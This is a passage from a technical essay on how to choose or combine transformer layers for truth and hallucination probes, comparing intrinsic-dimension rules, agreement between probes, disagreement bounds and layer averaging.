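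Most of these relationships were inverse. Layers with lower curvature did better, which supports choosing the layer with the lowest curvature, but layers with lower entropy also did better. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and performance on a broad knowledge test across the layers of Llama 3. That study measured entropy among the tokens of a prompt, whereas RankMe measures it across texts. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that layers are always better when their activations vary in more directions.

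A strong correlation across the layers of one model is also weak evidence for a selection rule. Performance often peaks near the middle layer, so any measure with a peak or a dip there will correlate with performance. Even a layer's distance from the middle would probably correlate with it. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) found such a dip in curvature, which reached its minimum at around layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Choosing the layer with the lowest curvature may therefore differ little from choosing the middle layer.

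*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) gives better reasons to care about intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues measured it across the layers of five 32-layer decoder-only models, using 20-token passages of ordinary text. In four of the models, intrinsic dimension had a broad peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

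The peak seems to depend on what the model has learned about language. It didn't appear in untrained models, and it was much smaller on text with shuffled words. Supervised probes for grammar and meaning and classifiers for sentiment and toxicity approached their best accuracy in the layers at the peak. In OPT, where the peak came in later layers, the probes improved later too.

Accuracy mostly stayed high after the peak in dimension, so the evidence supports choosing a layer at or after the peak, but not the peak layer specifically.

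### High dimension or low?

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and Cuturello, 2023) recommends almost the opposite rule, which is to choose a layer at a relative minimum of the curve. In its tests on transformers for proteins and images, hidden states were most informative about meaning where the dimension had fallen after its first peak. In the 12-layer example, this rule gives layer 9 if the bump at layer 2 doesn't count as a peak. The same curve can therefore justify layer 6, 9 or 11.

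Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens and tested the averages with a nearest-neighbour classifier, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained probes. A nearest-neighbour classifier works best when most of the distance between points reflects the property of interest, so it may perform better on more compressed layers. A trained probe can ignore irrelevant directions. PCA is more like the nearest-neighbour classifier, because irrelevant variation can distort the results of both.

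The first-effective-peak rule does not seem to have been tested independently yet, but Batra and colleagues compared several of the other measures. On encoder models, choosing the layer with the maximum intrinsic dimension was 0.90 percentage points worse than using the last layer. RankMe was the best single measure, gaining 0.45 of a possible 3.00 points over the last layer. But it was the worst of the seven criteria for hallucination detection on Mistral, so the ranking of these measures evidently depends on the models and tasks.

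Batra and colleagues did better by combining measures. Their index adds up scores for effective rank, intrinsic dimension and other properties of the singular values, plus a preference for layers about 80% of the way through the network. On encoders, the layers it chose scored 1.20 points higher than the last layer, or 0.73 points higher without the depth preference. On decoder-only models, the gain was only 0.11 of a possible 1.60 points, and this evidence is thin because it comes from four small models tested only on multiple-choice questions.

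### Errors in the dimension estimate

Noise can make TwoNN overestimate the dimension. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, and noise adds 9 to every squared distance. The distances become 3.16 and 3.23, so their ratio falls from 1.20 to 1.02. If every point were like this one, the estimated dimension would rise from 5.5 to 46.

A peak could therefore partly reflect noise rather than meaning. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) found early peaks in image-recognition networks that were consistent with this kind of inflation. For language models, Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by using GRIDE, an extension of TwoNN that compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 8th and the 16th. They varied the number of neighbours and chose a range where the estimate was stable.

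Their late peak was usually smaller than the first, whereas Wang and colleagues often found it higher. The choice of estimator might explain the difference, although the texts also varied. If it does, the maximum-dimension rule might work better with GRIDE than it did with TwoNN.

Small datasets also cause error. If the neighbour ratios are independent, the simple estimate $\hat d$ has a standard error of about $d/\sqrt{N}$. For a dimension of 20, this is 0.2 with 10,000 texts, about as many as Wang and colleagues used, but 1.0 with 400. Errors of that size could create false peaks where the curve is flat. A rule that takes the first peak is especially vulnerable, because a single false peak in the early layers can determine its choice. The problem should be somewhat smaller if, as is probable, neighbouring layers have similar errors.

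Contrast pairs can also distort the estimated dimension. If a dataset contains both members of each pair, a text's nearest neighbour may be its own partner, since the two differ only in the answer. If every text had its partner at distance 1 and the nearest text about another question at distance 2, the estimated dimension would be 1.4, however many ways the questions varied. Using several wordings of each question would have a similar effect. It makes more sense to use one text per question, or to calculate the dimension from the differences within pairs.

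### From supervised probes to unsupervised ones

Wang and colleagues trained all the probes in their test with labels, even when the rule for choosing the layer didn't use them. For an unsupervised probe, truth must also be salient, and in a layer rich in information, many other features can be more salient than truth.

RankMe can even favour layers where truth is less salient. Suppose that contrast-pair differences have ten coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. In a layer where none of the coordinates encodes truth, all ten singular values are about equal, so RankMe is about 10 and a PCA probe performs at chance. In a layer where truth shifts one coordinate by +3 or −3, a PCA probe is 99.9% accurate, but RankMe falls to 9.0 because that coordinate accounts for a larger share of the singular values. Picking the layer with the higher RankMe would therefore select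 the one that doesn't encode truth.

TwoNN has a different weakness. Once truth has split the differences into two well-separated groups, each point's two nearest neighbours are in its own group, so moving the groups further apart doesn't change any neighbour ratio. Truth could become twice as strong and overtake a distractor without changing the estimated dimension.

Intrinsic dimension seems to reveal little about truth directly. LID, a related method that Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores each answer by the intrinsic dimension around its hidden state. In tests by Wang and colleagues, its average AUROC was only 0.530 on Llama and 0.558 on Mistral. These results are compatible with the layer rule, since a measure can identify an informative layer without identifying the true answers. But the rule then depends on a link between dimension and useful information, which may not hold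 for every kind of probe.

The probes also differed in that they judged answers the model had written itself, so they could have used signs of its uncertainty as well as any representation of truth. In a contrast pair, the researcher supplies both answers, and uncertainty about the question is common to both texts. A layer where uncertainty is easy to read might therefore be good for detecting hallucinations but no better than others for CCS or PCA.

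The first peak may also come too early for an unsupervised probe. According to Cheng and colleagues, the peak is where supervised probes first approach their best accuracy. A PCA probe's accuracy can jump at a later layer, so the rule could choose a layer where the PCA probe is still at chance.

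## Does agreement between layers or runs identify a good layer?

Loss, cluster separation and geometry score each layer on its own. Another approach is to train an unsupervised probe at every layer, run all the probes on the same unlabelled questions, and prefer the layer whose probe gives answers that best match the others'. The hope is that probes that agree have all found the truth.

Let $f_\ell(q)$ be $1$ if the probe at layer $\ell$ answers "Yes" to question $q$ and $-1$ if it answers "No". For two layers $\ell$ and $k$, let $c_{\ell k}$ be the average of $f_\ell(q) f_k(q)$ over all questions. It is 1 if the probes always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and $-1$ if they never agree. With $L$ layers, the agreement score of layer $\ell$ is

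$$G(\ell) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{k \neq \ell} |c_{\ell k}|$$

The absolute value handles sign ambiguity, because it has the same effect as reversing one of the two probes whenever they agree on fewer than half of the questions. The same score can also measure agreement between restarts of CCS within a layer.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When the probes make independent errors, there is a good statistical argument for choosing a layer by agreement. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the accuracy of several classifiers from their answers alone, assuming the errors are independent given the right answer. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen et al., 2020) gives a solution that needs only three classifiers and a little algebra.

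Define a probe's edge as $e = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, so that guessing has an edge of 0 and perfect accuracy an edge of 1. Let $t(q)$ be the right answer, again $1$ or $-1$. The product $f_i t$ is $1$ when probe $i$ is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its average is $e_i$. Since $t^2 = 1$,

$$f_i f_j = (f_i t)(f_j t)$$

Suppose that "Yes" is right for half of the questions, that each probe answers "Yes" half the time, and that the errors are independent given the right answer. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

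$$c_{ij} = e_i e_j$$

The left side requires no labels. Three probes give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first probe is

$$e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

For example, suppose that three probes have these agreement rates:

| Pair | Questions on which they agree | Mean product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

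The first edge is $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$. The other two are 0.6 and 0.4, so the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

Under the same assumptions, the simpler rule of choosing the highest $G$ also works. Let $S$ be the sum of all the edges, and suppose they are positive. Probe $i$'s score is proportional to $e_i(S - e_i)$, and the difference between two probes is

$$e_i(S - e_i) - e_j(S - e_j) = (e_i - e_j)(S - e_i - e_j)$$

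The last factor is the sum of the other probes' edges. It is positive, so the more accurate probe always has the higher score.

Sampling error can distort the estimates because the formula often divides by a small number. With 400 questions, the mean product of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.05. If it came out as 0.19, the estimate for the first probe would rise from 90% to 95%. Fu and colleagues therefore solve every available triplet and take the mean or median of the estimates. In a 32-layer model, each layer belongs to 465 triplets.

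Unbalanced answers don't affect the ranking. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the covariance of two classifiers' answers instead of the mean product. If $b$ is the share of "Yes" questions minus the share of "No" questions, the covariance is

$$r_{ij} = (1 - b^2)\,e_i e_j$$

where the edges now come from balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on "Yes" questions and on "No" questions. At an 80/20 split, ignoring the factor $1 - b^2$ makes every edge look 20% smaller, but their order stays the same.

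Neither version determines the overall sign. Reversing all three probes leaves every product unchanged, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit the table equally well. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger resolve this by assuming that more than half of the classifiers are better than random. That assumption is reasonable for human annotators, but CCS and PCA probes have arbitrary signs. Scoville and colleagues suggest a pretraining step that breaks the symmetry between the two answers. This step could give the probes a common orientation with few or no labels.

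### Layers share their errors

The weak point is the assumption of independent errors, which *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) calls "often overly simplistic". This assumption is particularly doubtful for layers because each layer only adds to the hidden state it received, so neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. If the probe at layer 14 gets a question wrong, the one at layer 15 probably will too.

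Even classifiers that different people build separately can have dependent errors. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) examined more than 100 classifiers from various laboratories in a competition to detect DNA mutations. Using the true labels, they found groups of classifiers with strongly dependent errors.

Shared errors make the estimated accuracy too high. Suppose three layers are each 80% accurate, so their edges are 0.6. With independent errors, the mean products are 0.36 and the formula correctly returns 80%. If the errors of each pair of layers have a correlation of 0.5, the mean products rise to $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$ and the formula returns 91%.

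A distractor can make the estimated accuracy far too high. Suppose that the probes at three layers each follow a distractor on 95% of the questions, deviating from it independently, and that the distractor is unrelated to the truth. The mean product for each pair is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so each estimated edge is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$ and each estimated accuracy is 95%, but the true accuracy is 50%. The formula correctly measures how well the probes follow something they have in common, which in this case is the distractor.

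In the 2015 model of Jaffe and colleagues, each classifier depends on the right answer only through a hidden "teacher", and several classifiers can share one. They note that if all the classifiers share a teacher, the model is indistinguishable from the original model with that teacher as the right answer. So no analysis of the three layers' answers could reveal the problem.

### A bias towards the middle

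Shared errors can change the ranking even without a distractor. Suppose all 32 layers are 80% accurate, and the correlation between two layers' errors is 0.9 for neighbours, $0.9^2$ for layers two apart, and so on. Layer 1 then agrees with the other layers on 77% of questions on average, and layer 16 on 83%. Layer 16 agrees more only because it has close neighbours on both sides, while layer 1 has them on one side.

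The agreement rule might therefore do little more than pick a layer near the middle, so any test of it should include a fixed middle layer for comparison.

Comparing only distant layers, such as 8, 16 and 24, would reduce the correlation between neighbours, but it wouldn't remove a distractor present at all three depths. Another option is to compare probes from different language models. These should have fewer errors in common, although an opinion in the prompt could cause errors in all of them.

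### When do most layers find the truth?

In the two-feature model, a PCA probe follows a distractor at some layers and the truth at others. The agreement rule then favours whichever feature wins at more layers. Suppose that every probe follows its feature on 95% of questions, with independent deviations, and that the two features are unrelated. Two probes that follow the same feature agree on 90.5% of questions, and two that follow different features agree on 50%. These are the average agreement rates in a 32-layer model:

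| Layers that follow the truth | Agreement rate of a truth layer | Agreement rate of a distractor layer | Accuracy at the chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 77% | 62% | 95% |
| 12 | 64% | 75% | 50% |

In the sweeps of Maiya and colleagues, the PCA probes jumped to high accuracy in the first half of the network and stayed accurate until the last layer. If truth probes behaved the same way, most layers would follow the truth, and the agreement rule would choose one of them. The early layers might not agree with each other, since the probe at each one could have picked up a different feature. On Chinchilla, however, every layer that Farquhar and colleagues tried followed Alice's opinion, so the layers would have agreed on the wrong answers.

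The agreement rates for individual pairs of layers may be more useful than their average. If the probe switches from one feature to another at layer 11, layers 1–10 will mostly agree with each other, and so will layers 11–32, but the two blocks will agree with each other on only about half of the questions. A table of these rates would show where the switch happens, without any labels. It wouldn't show which block follows the truth, but a few trusted answers might be enough to choose between them.

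Jaffe and colleagues' 2015 paper has a more formal method for finding such groups. If all errors are independent, then $r_{ij}r_{kl} = r_{il}r_{kj}$ for any four classifiers, because both sides are proportional to the product of the same four edges. A dependence between $i$ and $j$ raises or lowers $r_{ij}$ and breaks the equality. The method adds up the violations for each pair of classifiers:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k,l \neq i,j} |r_{ij}r_{kl} - r_{il}r_{kj}|$$

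Pairs with a high score probably share a teacher, and a clustering algorithm turns the scores into groups. On one of the competition datasets, these groups recovered much of the structure found with the true labels.

The method is less suited to layers. In the simplified case the paper analyses, its guarantee requires more than three groups, but the layers of one model might contain only a truth group and a distractor group. Two groups are also too few for the accuracy formula, which requires three sources with independent errors.

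### What disagreement proves

Agreement doesn't prove that probes are right, but disagreement does prove that at least one is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two disagreeing probes is mistaken. If they disagree on a share $D$ of the questions, their error rates must add up to at least $D$, so their average accuracy is at most

$$1 - \frac{D}{2}$$

This bound holds even when errors are correlated, answers are unbalanced or distractors are present. If the probes at layers 6 and 7 disagree on 40% of questions after sign alignment, their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. The bound doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so it can help reject layers but can't confirm that a layer is good.

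Logical constraints can reveal errors in the same way. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement between classifiers with rules such as "an item can belong to at most one of these classes". When the predictions break a rule, at least one classifier must be wrong. On four real datasets, the method's accuracy estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies.

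We could check a truth probe in a similar way. If the probe at some layer classifies two incompatible statements as true, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", at least one of those answers is wrong. A probe that tracks a random word at the end of the prompt should often fail this check if the word varies independently of the statement. But a probe that tracks the beliefs of a character in the prompt will pass if those beliefs are coherent, even if they are mistaken.

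### Agreement between restarts

Agreement between runs has worked as an estimate of accuracy in ordinary supervised learning. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that the rate at which neural networks disagree on unlabelled data can be used to estimate their error. But CCS trains its probes without labels, so two runs can agree because both found the same distractor.

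In the Gemma 3 experiment described earlier, 70 of 100 CCS runs at the middle layer classified at least 90% of factual questions correctly. Any two of those runs must agree on at least 80% of the questions, so a researcher who looked for the largest group of similar runs would probably have found the truth. By contrast, in Farquhar and colleagues' random-word experiment, any two runs that perfectly separated "Banana" from "Shed" also agree on every question once their signs match, but neither has found the reviews' sentiment.

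High agreement between restarts therefore shows only that CCS reliably finds the same feature at that layer, and a very strong distractor could make the runs more consistent. Low agreement is more informative, because the disagreement bound applies to any two runs. Unlike keeping the lowest-loss restart, this check compares the runs' answers.

The PCA probe has no random starting weights, so refitting it to the same data gives the same direction. A researcher can instead fit it to different random samples of the questions. In the two-feature model, the resulting directions will differ most where truth and the distractor are about equally strong, since small changes in the data can then determine which one PCA finds. Low agreement between these directions would mark the depth of the jump, but again it wouldn't show whether the layers before or after the jump are better.

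### Averaging labelled probes across layers

If no reliable rule exists for choosing a layer, it may be better to average the probe outputs from several layers, which can cancel some of their errors. A majority vote of three probes that are each 80% accurate is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors.

*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging with supervised probes. The method reads the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. At each layer, it uses labels to find the most informative attention head (one of several parallel components that move information between tokens) and train a linear probe on it. It then takes the unweighted average of the probes' outputs across all layers. Across six models and four benchmarks, this had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 pairs. The exception was TruthfulQA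 with Qwen2.5-32B, where a method that learns how to combine layers scored 0.003 higher.

On three of the benchmarks, Guo and colleagues also compared the average with the single layer that looked best on the training data, and with a weighted average whose weights they fitted using labels. These are mean AUROCs over the six models:

| Benchmark | Best layer on training data | Fitted weights | Plain average |
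|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| TrueFalse | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| HELM | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.885 |

The plain average of all layers beat the selected layer in all 18 model-benchmark pairs, by 0.0055 to 0.0515. Fitting the weights did not help overall. When Guo and colleagues fitted them to only a sixteenth of the training data, the weighted average was worse than the plain one in every case, by up to 0.092. Averaging all layers also beat averaging only the first or second half of the network in all nine cases they tested.

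The choice of a single layer was sometimes very unstable, even with labels. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, a different layer was selected in each of the five training folds. But some of the gain on HELM may come from the restriction to one attention head. Replacing the heads with full hidden states improved the average on HELM by about 0.02 in five models, so a single head seems to miss useful information there.

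These results also show how much the layers' errors overlap. Guo and colleagues measure the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the spread of the scores. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, this ratio was 1.40 at the selected layer and 1.67 when scores were averaged across all layers. If 28 layers had independent errors and a ratio of 1.40 each, averaging them would raise the ratio to $1.40 \times \sqrt{28} = 7.4$, for an AUROC of almost 1. With a ratio of 0.70 each, the AUROC would still be above 0.99. The actual AUROC was 0.879, so the accuracy formula's assumption of independent errors was badly wrong for these probes.

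### Averaging only the best layers

LayerMix, the method from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, averages only the five best layers. Its main test covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Rule | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at 25% of the depth | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
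| Random layer | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Layer at 75% of the depth | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

LayerMix beats every fixed layer rule in the table, but it beats the oracle layer by only 0.002. Both LayerMix and HalluTracer train on labels, so neither result shows that an unsupervised probe would benefit from averaging.

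Averaging all layers gives less favourable results here than in HalluTracer. The average beats the oracle layer on FaithDial but falls below the middle layer on TruthfulQA, probably because it includes weak layers. LayerMix uses labels to avoid those layers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect deception, filters layers more leniently. It drops a layer only if the probe's training loss is 0.6 or higher (always predicting 50% would give about 0.69) and averages the rest. All six layers in its final probes passed this filter.

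The same comparison includes CCS, whose mean AUROC was 0.537. The comparison may be unfair to CCS, because every method had to use the same stored hidden states of factual and hallucinated texts. But if the individual probes are this close to chance, averaging them may not help much.

### Consensus without labels

Canavan and colleagues tested ensembles that use agreement instead of labels to combine their members. They took either 128 or 256 probes from a single layer, using random directions in one version and the leading principal components in another. Their consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time:

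1. Use the next probe to label the training questions.
2. Compare its labels with those of the current ensemble.
3. Give the probe a weight of $1$ if they agree on more than half of the questions, and $-1$ otherwise.
4. Add its weighted score to the ensemble.

The weights keep the probes from cancelling each other out, but they don't measure how good each probe is. A probe that agrees with the ensemble on 51% of questions gets the same weight as one that agrees on 95%. Choosing the layer and the final sign still required labels.

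The consensus among principal components may carry little information. Their scores are uncorrelated on the training data by construction, so a new component will often agree with the ensemble on close to half of the questions, which makes its sign almost arbitrary. With random directions, reversing the probes that disagree biases the ensemble towards high-variance directions, so the ensemble may often find the same dominant feature as an ordinary PCA probe.

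The ensembles made the probes more robust to some distractors but didn't solve the problem. Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the probes so that each probe's scores had the same variance. This made performance worse on the prompts with a professor's opinion.

Consensus weighting would be easy to apply across layers, with one CCS or PCA probe per layer, but there doesn't seem to be a published test of this. One of the closest methods, from Mallen and colleagues, combines unsupervised probes from every layer, but only to detect prompts on which the model might not be tracking the truth. Another, EAGLE, which Guo and colleagues cite, averages a model's scores for possible next words across layers while the model evaluates its own answer, rather than combining unsupervised truth probes.

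Under the two-feature model, a vote across layers should follow whichever feature most layers follow. If 22 of 32 layers follow the truth and the rest follow one distractor, the vote matches the truth on nearly every question. If only 12 layers follow the truth, the vote follows the distractor and is about 50% accurate, whereas choosing one layer at random would still find a truth layer 38% of the time.

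A second weighting from Canavan and colleagues might handle this case better. It uses labels from an easy task, comparing numbers, and gives each probe a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{easy}} - 0.5}{0.1}\right)$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 on the easy task gets about 20 times the weight of one at chance. This could let a minority of layers outvote the rest. If five layers had probes with an AUROC of 0.8 and 27 had probes at chance, the five would have 79% of the total weight. A probe that follows a professor's opinion should be close to chance on number comparisons that mention no professor, so it would get little weight. The ensemble would still fail if the probes at every layer followed the distractor.
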